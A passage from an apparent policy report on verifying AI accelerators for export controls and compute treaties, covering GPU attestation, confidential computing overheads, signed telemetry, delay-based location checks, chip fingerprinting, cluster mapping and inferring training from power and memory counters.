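Nvidia already uses some of this technology. Gu and colleagues observed an SPDM session between the H100 and its driver, and the H100's attestation key follows the same idea as DICE. Nvidia also uses SPDM for attestation in several network cards and switches, which could help a verifier learn how chips are connected.

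Caliptra is the most complete, because it includes the circuit design and firmware as well as a specification. The CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that maintains it, says that Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. The added hardware would cost very little, because it takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre on a chip that may measure 800 square millimetres. Caliptra produces its certificates in under 200 milliseconds.

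Open source would also let a rival state inspect the design, but the state would still need evidence that the factory built that design. The specification does not cover certification or the physical integration of the block, and it leaves the manufacturer to secure the process that installs the chip's secrets. An inspector could not tell from the source code whether someone had copied the keys at the factory.

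### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets a customer run a workload on a machine without exposing the workload to the machine's owner. The host's processor creates a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's operating system cannot read, and the GPU encrypts whatever passes between itself and the virtual machine. The customer uses attestation to check both before sending secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights.

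In confidential mode, the GPU also blocks most of the host's access to its internals. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million register locations on an H100. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, in confidential mode. Nvidia has not documented what most of those 1,042 registers do, and the researchers called on it to explain why they need to stay accessible.

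*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes confidential computing modes that cover up to eight GPUs, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes coverage of a full rack with Vera Rubin. Older accounts often describe a limit of one GPU, which applied to the H100's original mode. Because of that limit, Gu and colleagues had to test a single GPU on an eight-GPU server.

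| Generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, original mode | 1 GPU | None |
| Hopper, "Protected PCIe" mode | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 host processors | Protected |

Large training runs are still much bigger than these groups. A run on 10,000 Blackwell GPUs would need at least 1,250 groups, and a verifier would need further evidence that they were all working on the same model.

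*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of how much confidential computing slows AI workloads. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads on a server with eight B200s, with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on reduced throughput by about 1–3% for well-configured inference, 30–40% for unadapted standard software, and 10–13% for training on all eight GPUs.

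Most of the avoidable loss of speed comes from sending commands to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One inference program sent about 185 commands for each step of its output, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51 milliseconds. Bundling each step's commands into one removes nearly all of this delay. In a synthetic test, it reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

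The problem is harder to fix for training because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and encrypting this traffic reduces the bandwidth between them by about 10–18%. With the measured overhead, a 90-day training run would take about 9 to 13 days longer.

Nvidia's own tests broadly agree on inference. The company advertises up to 98% of normal performance, and its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports throughput losses of 1.0–7.5% on the newer B300, depending on the load. The benchmark by Asad and Grunseid did not include the time attestation takes, but Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to later requests.

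Signed telemetry does not itself incur these overheads, because a chip can sign a report without encrypting its work. Fleet Intelligence already does this for firmware. A treaty would add the 10–13% overhead to training only if it also required confidential mode, perhaps to protect a company's model from inspectors.

Confidential mode can make verification harder. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the customer's program is doing. A regulator would want the counters for much the same reason. Nvidia's development mode keeps the encryption and restores access to the counters, but a customer with secrets to protect would have good reason to object to it.

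Some readings remain available with confidential computing on, including power and utilisation, which Asad and Grunseid recorded. In one test with unadapted software, turning on confidential computing reduced utilisation from 74% to 57% and power from 687 to 543 watts, because the GPU spent more time waiting. A verifier that inferred the type of work from these readings would need to know whether confidential computing was on.

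### Why correct firmware does not make the readings true

Even if a GPU runs approved firmware, the operator can change a reading in the driver or the agent after the GPU has taken it, and the GPU would still pass attestation.

None of the 31 fields in Nvidia's token contains a power, utilisation or traffic reading. Adding such readings to the existing comparison would not work, because a manifest can list only values that Nvidia knows in advance, such as the correct hash for a given firmware build. There is no correct value for a chip's power draw at a given time.

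A smaller problem is that a pass applies only to the moment when the chip answered, and Fleet Intelligence repeats the check only once a day by default. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that once the firmware loads, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. A regulator could therefore extend a pass to later readings if it knew the chip had not restarted in between, but today information about restarts also comes through the host.

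Confidential computing offers a partial solution. The operator could run the driver and a reporting program inside a confidential virtual machine, and the host's processor would measure the machine's software and sign that measurement. Intel's service already combines this evidence with the GPU's in a single token. If the regulator had approved that exact software, it would have some reason to trust the software's readings.

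The regulator would then be relying on far more than the GPU. It would have to examine a complete operating system and approve it again after each update. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on security flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. They also found a weakness in the link between the driver and the H100. The two exchange commands through memory that the host can write to, and the GPU encrypts the contents but not the pointers that show which command comes next. A hostile host might therefore be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. If the driver used this link to request readings, the regulator would need a way to detect missing or out-of-order readings.

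### Signing the readings themselves

A more direct solution is for the GPU to sign the counter values before they leave the chip. Two hourly records might look like this:

| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | 4410…8837 | 4410…8837 |
| Number of restarts | 31 | 31 |
| Sequence number | 7,412 | 7,413 |
| Seconds since restart | 1,209,600 | 1,213,200 |
| Total energy, megajoules | 846.72 | 849.24 |
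| Regulator's nonce | 19d4…c07e | e5a2…3b61 |

Each record would also include the firmware hash and a signature over all the fields. The energy total rose by 2.52 megajoules in 3,600 seconds, so the GPU drew 700 watts on average. If the next record to arrive were number 7,415, the regulator would know 7,414 was missing. It could still calculate the energy used during the gap, as long as the restart count had not changed.

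The chip does not need to know the date, because a record containing the regulator's nonce must have been made between the time the regulator sent the nonce and the time the reply arrived. If the regulator sends nonces at 09:00 and 10:00 and gets prompt replies, the chip's own clock should have advanced by about 3,600 seconds between them. A much smaller advance would suggest that someone had slowed the clock, which would make average power and any rate of work look higher than they were.

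How far the signed values can be trusted also depends on which part of the chip supplies them. In the simplest version, firmware reads the counters and passes the readings to the security processor to sign. Nvidia could probably add this to existing GPUs with an update, since those GPUs already have the sensors and a signing key, but the signature would be only as trustworthy as the firmware. Attestation would then matter more than it does now, because the regulator could use it to check that the approved firmware produced the readings.

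A stronger version would copy the values directly from the counters to the signing circuit. Caliptra already treats its boot measurements this way. According to a presentation at Hot Chips (2023), a conference for chip designers, firmware can request a signature on the measurement registers but cannot choose the key or change the contents. Applying the same rule to activity counters would require new silicon, but it would prevent compromised firmware from changing the values.

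Transmitting the records would be easy, since hourly one-kilobyte records from 10,000 GPUs would amount to 240 megabytes a day. It is harder to persuade chipmakers to add a feature that few of their customers have asked for.

### Who should check the evidence

The simplest arrangement for a regulator is to let Nvidia check the chips. The regulator sends a nonce, receives a signed token and needs very little expertise. But Nvidia's service collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU it checks, so the company would learn roughly where the chips were connected and how often the regulator checked them. An outage of the service could also block checks. Intel warns that when its own service relies on Nvidia's to check a GPU, it cannot issue a token if Nvidia's is unavailable.

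A regulator could instead run the comparison on its own computer. Nvidia's *Command Reference* describes a tool that accepts a nonce from the user, reads a GPU's evidence from a file and checks it locally. The regulator could send the operator a nonce, get the evidence back as a file, and check it without sending it to Nvidia.

A regulator would still need Nvidia's manifests and revocation data. Anyone can download the manifests from a public server, according to a wiki page of the IETF group that works on attestation, so a regulator could keep its own archive and notice if Nvidia later changed one. The revocation data, however, has to be current. In Intel's sample, the certificates for the GPUs' reports do not expire until 9999, so revocation is in practice the only way to stop accepting a stolen key.

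With direct checking, the regulator no longer relies on Nvidia's verdict, but it still depends on Nvidia's keys and manifests. If Nvidia certified a key that was not inside a GPU, or published a manifest for firmware with a hidden function, the regulator's own check would still pass. A US agency enforcing export rules might accept that risk. China would have more reason to worry, because the US government could pressure Nvidia, an American company.

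The Trusted Computing Group similarly notes that if a state forces a cloud provider to install compromised software, a matching hash is no reassurance to a customer who does not know what the software does. The group recommends independent audits, or publishing the software along with a public log that nobody can edit undetected. Most of the firmware behind Nvidia's confidential computing is closed source, so a rival state would first need Nvidia to show it to inspectors the state trusts.

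## Where a chip is and what it is connected to

A valid signature shows which chip answered a challenge, but not which country the chip is in. This gap matters most for export controls. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. The aim is to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion", according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server telemetry and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations.

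Delay measurements would be better evidence of a chip's location than the label the operator types into Fleet Intelligence. How much they prove depends on which device replies and how quickly it can do so.

### Why satellite positioning is unsuitable

One way to locate chips would be to put a GPS receiver in every server. One problem is that satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out. The operator could run a cable to an antenna on the roof, but the verifier would then have to trust that the cable led to that roof.

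GPS signals are also easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares ways of locating chips. It cites research showing that a GPS signal can be faked for about $200. A small transmitter next to the receiver could make a server in Shenzhen report a position in Kuala Lumpur, apparently accurate to a few metres.

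O'Gara and colleagues suggest that authenticated satellite signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system, would be harder to fake. An operator could still record genuine signals in one place and replay them in another, so the receiver might also need a secure clock to detect the delay.

Another approach is to infer a device's location from nearby mobile phone masts, wifi routers or its internet address. This also relies on equipment that an operator can imitate or reroute.

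| Method | How it locates a chip | Accuracy, according to IAPS | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | A receiver calculates its own position | 3–100 m | Easy to fake; poor reception indoors |
| Surrounding networks | Software matches nearby networks to known places | 50–500 m | Relies on insecure public equipment |
| Reply delay | Servers at known places time the chip's replies | 10–1,000 km | Coarse; needs servers nearby |

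Brass and Aarne consider the first two methods adequate for an operator that is very worried about being caught, such as a closely supervised international company. For anyone with a stronger reason to cheat, they prefer reply delay, even though it is thousands of times less precise.

### From a reply time to a distance

A landmark server is a computer at a known place that sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

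distance ≤ *v* × (*T* − *P*) / 2

Here *v* is the speed of the signal, *T* is the round-trip time and *P* is the time the chip spends processing the challenge.

Suppose a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, and the processing time is negligible. If the signal travelled through ordinary optical fibre all the way, at about 200,000 kilometres a second, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. But an operator might use radio or satellite links, which are faster, for part of the route. A regulator that wants a limit nobody can break should therefore use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, which puts the chip at most 1,500 km away.

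The regulator must also be careful about how much processing time it subtracts. Suppose it subtracts 4 milliseconds, but the operator gets the chip to answer in 1. At fibre speed, the chip could then be 300 km outside the calculated circle. Subtracting nothing is safe, but it adds 100 km to the circle's radius for each millisecond the chip actually needs.

One landmark can be enough to show that a chip is not in a particular country. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km. The island of Hainan in southern China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. It could still be in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Vietnam. Brass and Aarne treat ruling out a country as a separate "anti-smuggling" problem, and consider it much closer to a practical solution than finding a chip that could be anywhere.

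Additional landmarks narrow the area. Suppose servers A and B are 1,200 km apart, and a round trip to the chip takes 8 milliseconds from A and 7 from B. At fibre speed, the chip is within 800 km of A and 700 km of B. The two circles overlap in a lens about 300 km wide and 900 km long, and a third server to the north or south could rule out much of its length. Under the stricter assumption that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the lens would be 1,050 km wide.

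### Why delay can only make a chip seem farther away

An operator can make a chip 300 km away appear to be 3,000 km away by delaying its reply. It cannot make a distant chip appear nearby, because the chip has to receive the nonce before signing it, and neither the nonce nor the reply can travel faster than light.

A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the answering device is nearby. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the device is far away, because a congested network or an operator adding delay on purpose could also cause it. O'Gara and colleagues propose that if the measurements cannot rule out a restricted country, regulators should treat the chip as if it might be there. AI Frontiers similarly describes a suspiciously wide area of possible locations, possibly the whole globe, as a red flag. This rule would cause some false alarms, but it would also give honest operators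 a reason to provide a good connection.

Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so the physical limit is usually much larger than the true distance. Many location systems instead estimate distance from the delays of ordinary traffic. If traffic in a region typically travelled at 100,000 km per second, detours included, a 10-millisecond round trip would suggest a distance of 500 km.

An operator can fool such an estimate. Brass and Aarne give the example of dark fibre, unused cable that a company can rent for a private and more direct route. With a straight enough cable, the chip in this example could be 1,000 km away but appear to be only 500 km away. The physical limit would still hold. Estimates are useful for choosing which chips to investigate, but a regulator that wants to prove where a chip is should rely on the limit.

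O'Gara and colleagues note that attackers could also disable a landmark server by flooding it with traffic, or hack its clock. A clock running at half speed would measure 10 milliseconds as 5, which would halve the calculated distance. They recommend using many well-protected landmarks and repeating the measurements, and they cite a protocol that still finds the right region when attackers control some of the landmarks.

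### How accurate delay checks are

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports tests of delay checks on rented GPUs. In one test, a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia measured its delay to 30 public reference points. The tightest limit these delays put on its location was a circle with a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out nine of 11 decoy cities, but not Reykjavik.

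Alpay and Alpay had 169 measurement devices around the world contact a machine with a B200. One device reported a reply in less than a millisecond, although its registered location was much too far away for that, probably because the location was wrong. Measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 decoys. The nearest device received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was at most 79 km away. For an older V100, the nearest device was farther away, so the tightest limit was 298 km, and the final estimate was accurate only to within 270 km.

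The accuracy therefore depends mostly on having a landmark nearby. CSET puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). To confirm that a chip is within that distance, a landmark would need a reply in about a third of a millisecond. In practice, the landmark would have to be in the same metropolitan area as the chip.

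AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could provide good accuracy worldwide. If 500 landmarks were spread evenly over all land outside Antarctica, each would cover a circle about 290 km in radius. That is often enough to identify the country, though not near borders. Even an accuracy of 20 miles (32 km) would not distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in a data centre across the strait in Johor, Malaysia.

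Knowing just the country a chip is in would help US officials. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, doesn't know which exported chips to investigate first. Location checks would let BIS set aside chips that very probably haven't been smuggled.

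### CSET's comparison of methods

In its September 2026 report, CSET compared location checks based on reply delay with other ways a regulator might find out where a chip is. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, told Tavenner in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team reviewed five categories: visits by inspectors, inspections by mail or by video, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation included satellites, surrounding networks and reply delay, which CSET calls "ping-based location verification".

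CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only reply delay and visits by inspectors met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or too inaccurate. A video inspection, for example, might show a staged room. Avellar and Grunewald add that an operator could now use AI to generate the video.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two remaining methods. In every scenario, delay checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This comparison covers only the initial search for suspicious chips. CSET would still send inspectors to follow up on the leads, because a landmark server cannot search a building or question its owner.

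The report calls the cost of delay checks "feasible but non-trivial". Earlier estimates from IAPS differ widely. Brass and Aarne thought that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. At that price, $1 million would pay for ten servers for four years, which might be enough to cover a few smuggling routes in Southeast Asia, but not the world. A regulator could reduce the cost by renting existing servers, as the developers of a demonstration with H100s did.

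These sums are small compared with the trade a network would monitor. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A network costing $12.5 million a year would have cost $25 million over those two years, or about $56 per smuggled chip. Chipmakers, data centres and investigators would have additional costs.

CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, then decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. It also wants one body to know the intended location of every chip and to keep checking it, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. For the landmark and reporting servers, CSET recommends an independent operator certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. Under Nvidia's new requirement, by contrast,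 Nvidia would run the service that checks its own customers.

Delay checks also have limits that better servers would not fix. Avellar and Grunewald note that they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running to reply. O'Gara and colleagues raise the problem of air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to the internet, often for good security reasons, so a landmark cannot contact the chips there.

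Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. A company in China could rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips would all pass a location check. Martin says Nvidia also plans to implement the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access, but enforcing them requires information about customers.

### The limit applies to whichever device answers

The formula gives the maximum distance between the landmark and the device that sent the reply. A signature is needed to show that this device was the right chip, and it must be part of the reply that the landmark times. If Nvidia times only replies from the agent on the host computer, it will locate the host. For example, a server in Malaysia could answer quickly while forwarding readings from GPUs in China.

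Timing a signed reply prevents this kind of relay. If the server in Malaysia has to forward each challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, the extra round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds by fibre, or 17 at the speed of light in a vacuum. This delay makes the chip appear too far away. Both the signature and the timing are needed to show that a particular chip is within a certain distance.

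The time a chip takes to sign can vary, though. If a GPU took between 50 and 55 milliseconds, the regulator could subtract only 50, and the remaining 5 could add as much as 500 km of uncertainty. Alpay and Alpay cite a solution called distance bounding, which Brands and Chaum presented in 1993. It keeps the slow signing out of the timed exchange. The chip chooses some secret random bits and commits to them, so that it can't change them later. The landmark then sends random bits one at a time, and the chip immediately combines each with its next secret bit and returns the result. After the last reply, the chip reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange. A nearby decoy without the secret bits would have to guess the answers, and its chance of guessing 30 in a row would be about one in a billion.

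All this depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Suppose a smuggler extracts the key from a GPU, copies it to a small computer in Malaysia and ships the GPU to China. The computer can complete the exchange by itself. Its signatures are valid and its replies are fast, so the landmark correctly calculates that the computer is in Malaysia, and the regulator concludes that the GPU is there too.

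### Fingerprints instead of keys

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by its physical properties. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model, and software can measure some of them. A thief who copied the key would not have copied these differences.

Their program has the GPU's streaming multiprocessors read and increase a shared counter at about the same time, and it records the number each one gets. The order in which they reach the counter depends partly on tiny differences in the hardware. A number from the verifier, called a seed, determines which thread takes part in each multiprocessor and how long it waits. The program repeats this for many rounds, and the combined results are the chip's fingerprint for that seed.

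The seed serves the same purpose as a nonce. If each chip had only one fingerprint, an operator could record it and then ship the chip away. The verifier would therefore record fingerprints for many seeds before the chip was sold, and use a new seed for each check.

Tee and Happel ran the program on 24 rented H200 GPUs, ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the registered record and the other two as tests, then matched each test to the closest registered fingerprint. The match was the right GPU 98.8% of the time with a single test run, and 100% of the time (95% confidence interval 98.5–100%) when they took the better match from two runs.

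This result is promising for such a simple method, but picking the right chip out of 24 is easier than catching someone who deliberately swaps chips. A smuggler with thousands of H200s could search for one that closely resembled the chip they wanted to replace. The verifier would need to know how often two chips in a very large population are similar enough to be confused. Tee and Happel also say that researchers still have to test whether fingerprints remain stable when a GPU ages, changes temperature or moves to another site.

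The more serious difficulty is variation in the running time. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is the processing time *P* in the distance formula. A variation of 1% is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km through fibre and back, which is more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that an operator could hide a longer journey in this variation, or gain time by overclocking the chip or optimising the program. To keep the uncertainty below 100 km, the verifier would have to know the running time to within one millisecond, or about one part in 2,900.

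Using the key to check timing and the fingerprint to check identity wouldn't solve the problem. A decoy with a copied key could answer the timed challenge itself, then forward the fingerprint challenge to the real chip in Shenzhen. Forwarding would add only about 25 milliseconds to a wait of nearly three seconds. A much shorter program would help, because a 1% variation in a running time of 29 milliseconds would correspond to only 29 km. But it would collect much less information about the chip, and Tee and Happel have not tested whether that would be enough to identify it.

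Registration would also be slow. Daily checks for five years would require 1,825 seeds for each chip. With eight runs per seed, the maker would have to run the program for almost 12 hours on every chip before selling it. For the millions of chips already in use, somebody would have to record the fingerprints and make sure that the operator had not already swapped any of the chips.

Alpay and Alpay developed a similar idea for customers who rent a GPU and do not trust the provider. Their program measures how long each multiprocessor takes to reach different regions of the GPU's memory. It produces a "topology certificate", a small file containing a summary of these measurements, the network delays, and hashes that reveal later changes. The program needs neither administrator rights nor a key from the manufacturer.

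The memory delays also reveal the type of GPU. In an H200, the multiprocessors form two groups of 66, and reaching the other group's memory takes 31 extra clock cycles. A B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon with 74 active multiprocessors each, and crossing between them takes 30 extra cycles. The V100 showed no such split. A provider that charged for a B200 but supplied a V100 would therefore have trouble faking the measurements.

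The certificates are less convincing as proof that one particular chip is in one particular place. The pattern of delays was extremely stable on an RTX 5090 during six hours of heavy use, and the program distinguished it perfectly from an RTX PRO 6000. But those are two different products, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that chips of the same model also differ. They also argue that the fingerprint prevents a relay, but their B200 test doesn't establish this. The measurement devices timed replies from a network port on the host, while the GPU's measurements took about 2.5 seconds and were not part of those replies, so the host could have been in the right city with the GPU somewhere else.

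Fingerprints currently seem most useful as an additional check on identity. If a regulator suspected that someone had copied a key, it could run the fingerprint program while an inspector stood next to the machine, when the 2.9 seconds would not matter.

### Chips that locate each other

An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly check whether their neighbours are still there. This would also make smuggling harder, because a smuggler would have to move the whole group to pass the checks. The checks show that the machines are together, but not where they are.

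Timing messages between chips would work well alongside landmark servers. Timing can be far more precise inside a building because messages don't cross the public internet. If two chips could exchange a message in 5 microseconds, including processing, they would be at most 750 metres apart. If a landmark then located one chip to within 44 km, the other chips in the hall would have to be within 45 km. A group of chips could also sign a list of its members, which would give the regulator its first information about how they are connected.

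### Why fast links matter for training

When a company installs a chip, it also decides which other chips that chip can work with. A thousand accelerators in separate offices can run models that answer many questions from users, but they are poorly suited to training one large model.

Suppose two groups of chips each hold a complete copy of a model with 100 billion weights. After every training step, they have to combine their gradients, the calculated adjustments to those weights. At two bytes each, the gradients total 200 gigabytes. If each group has 64 chips and each chip has a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, sending them takes about 0.06 seconds. Over a single 10-gigabit-per-second internet line, it takes 160 seconds. If each step's calculation took 10 seconds, chips linked by that line would spend most of their time waiting.

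A regulator that knows which chips have fast connections can estimate the largest training run those chips could carry out. It can also more easily detect an operator that reports one large run as many small ones. The operator could plausibly claim that chips in separate halls without a fast link are doing separate jobs, but it would need to explain why chips doing separate jobs exchange terabytes every hour.

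### What link telemetry could show

Because Nvidia's NVLink counters do not identify the chip at the other end of a link, an operator could hide an unregistered chip among registered ones. Suppose it connects three registered chips, A, B and C, to an unregistered chip, D, and each of the four sends 10 terabytes to each of the others. A, B and C each report sending and receiving 30 terabytes, so their combined totals are 90 terabytes in each direction. Because these totals balance, the counters give no indication that D exists.

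If chip A instead kept a separate signed counter for each neighbour, it would report 10 terabytes exchanged with B, 10 with C and 10 with a device that could not identify itself. The regulator would then know that an unregistered device was connected and how much data it had exchanged with A.

Most clusters are too large for one chip to detect everything in them. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a server's processor can detect its own network connections but may have no information about the rest of the cluster, and that network cards and switches only receive information about the devices directly connected to them. Signed lists of the GPUs in each server would therefore not show that an ordinary data-centre network joined the servers into one large cluster.

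The regulator would have to combine the neighbour lists from the GPUs, network cards and switches. If switch 12 lists switch 40 as a neighbour, switch 40's list should include switch 12. The regulator could follow these connections to draw a map of the cluster and count the GPUs on it. The map would show which chips could work together, and the traffic counters would show whether they had exchanged enough data to have done so.

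Software that produces such maps already exists. O'Gara and colleagues mention Nvidia's tools for managing clusters and networks, which give operators detailed information about their own equipment. But it isn't clear that the map would stay accurate if an operator tried to falsify it. Data centres also buy equipment from different suppliers, so a regulator could not rely on one company's tools.

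### Proposals for verifiable cluster configuration

O'Gara and colleagues discuss two designs that would both verify the size of a cluster and limit it.

| | Fixed set | Adjustable cap |
|---|---|---|
| Who can communicate at full speed | Chips that the maker assigned to the same pod | Any authorised chips, up to a maximum number |
| How chips enforce it | They test for new connections or changed firmware and shut down if they find any | They check each other's cryptographic identity before exchanging data |
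| How the limit changes | It doesn't, except perhaps to replace broken chips | A regulator or other trusted body authorises a new cap |
| Main difficulty | Repairs | An attacker might forge or bypass an authorisation |

In the fixed-set design, which O'Gara and colleagues credit to Kulp and others, chips have fast connections within a pod but very slow connections to anything outside it. An operator could buy several pods but would struggle to combine them for a large training run. Repairs are a practical problem because chips fail fairly often and every replacement would need permission to join its pod. If 5% failed each year, a company with 10,000 chips would have to replace more than one a day.

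The adjustable cap is more flexible because the same hardware could serve a university with permission to connect 256 chips and a large AI company with permission to connect 100,000. If the regulator lowered the cap, the chips would reduce or shut down their communication with other chips. This remote control is also a risk for the operator, which might worry that a foreign government could break up its cluster during a political dispute.

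Both designs need a way to stop an unapproved chip from joining the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all data leaving an accelerator, so that only chips with the right key can read it. Whoever distributes the keys can then decide which chips may work together, and the record of distributed keys also lists the cluster's members.

O'Gara and colleagues noted in 2025 that the H100 could encrypt traffic to its host but would probably need additional circuits to encrypt NVLink. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink now provides part of the necessary hardware, but a regulator would need a new system for distributing the keys. Chips without this encryption could instead undergo occasional random identity checks. O'Gara and colleagues expect these to be less secure, since an operator might connect unapproved chips between checks.

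A regulator that only wants information would not need the chips to block unknown devices. The chips could check each other's identities when they connect and sign the result. Operators would probably find this easier to accept, and a software fault would produce a wrong report instead of stopping a training run.

### Moved chips and unreported links

A map of the cluster can include only equipment that reports its connections. An operator could send data from a GPU to the host's processor, through an ordinary network card and on to a GPU in another group. The GPUs would have no record of where the data ended up. O'Gara and colleagues expect this route to slow training, and suggest discouraging it further by adding delay to the host connection. The delay would also slow legitimate work that uses the connection.

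The operator would not have to tamper with every chip, either. Two large groups of chips could train separate copies of the same model and exchange only their combined gradients through a few compromised devices. If each group had 5,000 chips, tampering with one or two in each might be enough to connect the groups, which would take far less work than breaking the protection on all 10,000.

New training methods make slow connections more useful by exchanging updates less often. In the earlier example, exchanging 200 gigabytes over an internet line took 160 seconds, which is far too long to repeat at every step. If the groups exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, the exchange would add an average of 0.32 seconds per step. Training this way may need more steps or produce a weaker model, but AI companies have a reason to improve it because they want to combine data centres in different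 places. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken limits on cluster size much more than it weakens location checks, because each chip still has a physical location.

An operator could also hide chips by disconnecting a server, claiming it is broken and installing it in another building with switches that don't report. If the GPUs stop answering challenges, landmark servers can't locate them, and the last signed neighbour list will show only where they used to be connected. The regulator will know which chips are missing but will need an inspector or another source of information to find them.

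## Inferring the kind of work from a chip's counters

A regulator may know that a thousand registered chips share fast connections in one hall without knowing whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. No GPU counter directly records whether a chip is doing training or inference, so the regulator has to infer the kind of work from readings such as power and memory use.

The main evidence that this can work comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia. MIRI has an interest in the result because it has proposed an international agreement that would restrict training, as noted in its *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers. Ansari cites earlier classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy in records from an MIT computing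 cluster, but found no systematic test against people who disguise their work, which is what Rahman and Tajdari carried out.

### The physical traces of training

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions from some data. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how each weight contributed to the errors. In the optimizer update, it adjusts the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

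The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. For each layer, the forward pass multiplies the layer's inputs by its weights. The backward pass does two multiplications of about the same size, one to find how the error depends on the layer's weights and one for how it depends on the layer's inputs. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), and the backward pass takes about four. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token in inference and about 420 billion in training.

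Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove this extra work. That is true for each token, but the counters do not show how many tokens a chip has processed. Training on 1,000 tokens takes about as much arithmetic as reading a 3,000-token prompt, so either could produce a high energy reading.

The pattern over time is more informative. Training repeats its three phases thousands of times. The chip draws less power during the optimizer update, when it mostly moves data, and again when it waits for results from other chips. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that the power readings of eight servers training a 70-billion-weight Llama model formed a square wave, with regular drops on all eight. A server answering questions usually has a less regular pattern, because requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths.

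Memory use also differs between training and inference. A chip doing inference stores the weights and some information about the current conversations. A chip doing training stores the weights, the gradients, the optimizer's running averages and the intermediate results that the backward pass will need. In a common set-up, training takes 16 bytes per weight before counting those intermediate results, while inference takes two. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 112 gigabytes for training and 14 for inference. Memory use typically climbs during the first training steps and then levels off.

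None of these signs is enough by itself. Processing a long prompt, for example, takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory, much as training does. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of inference and other forward-only work on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range they had measured for training, so a rule based on this ratio alone would have flagged about a third of the configurations as training.

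### Nine counters and 1,404 runs

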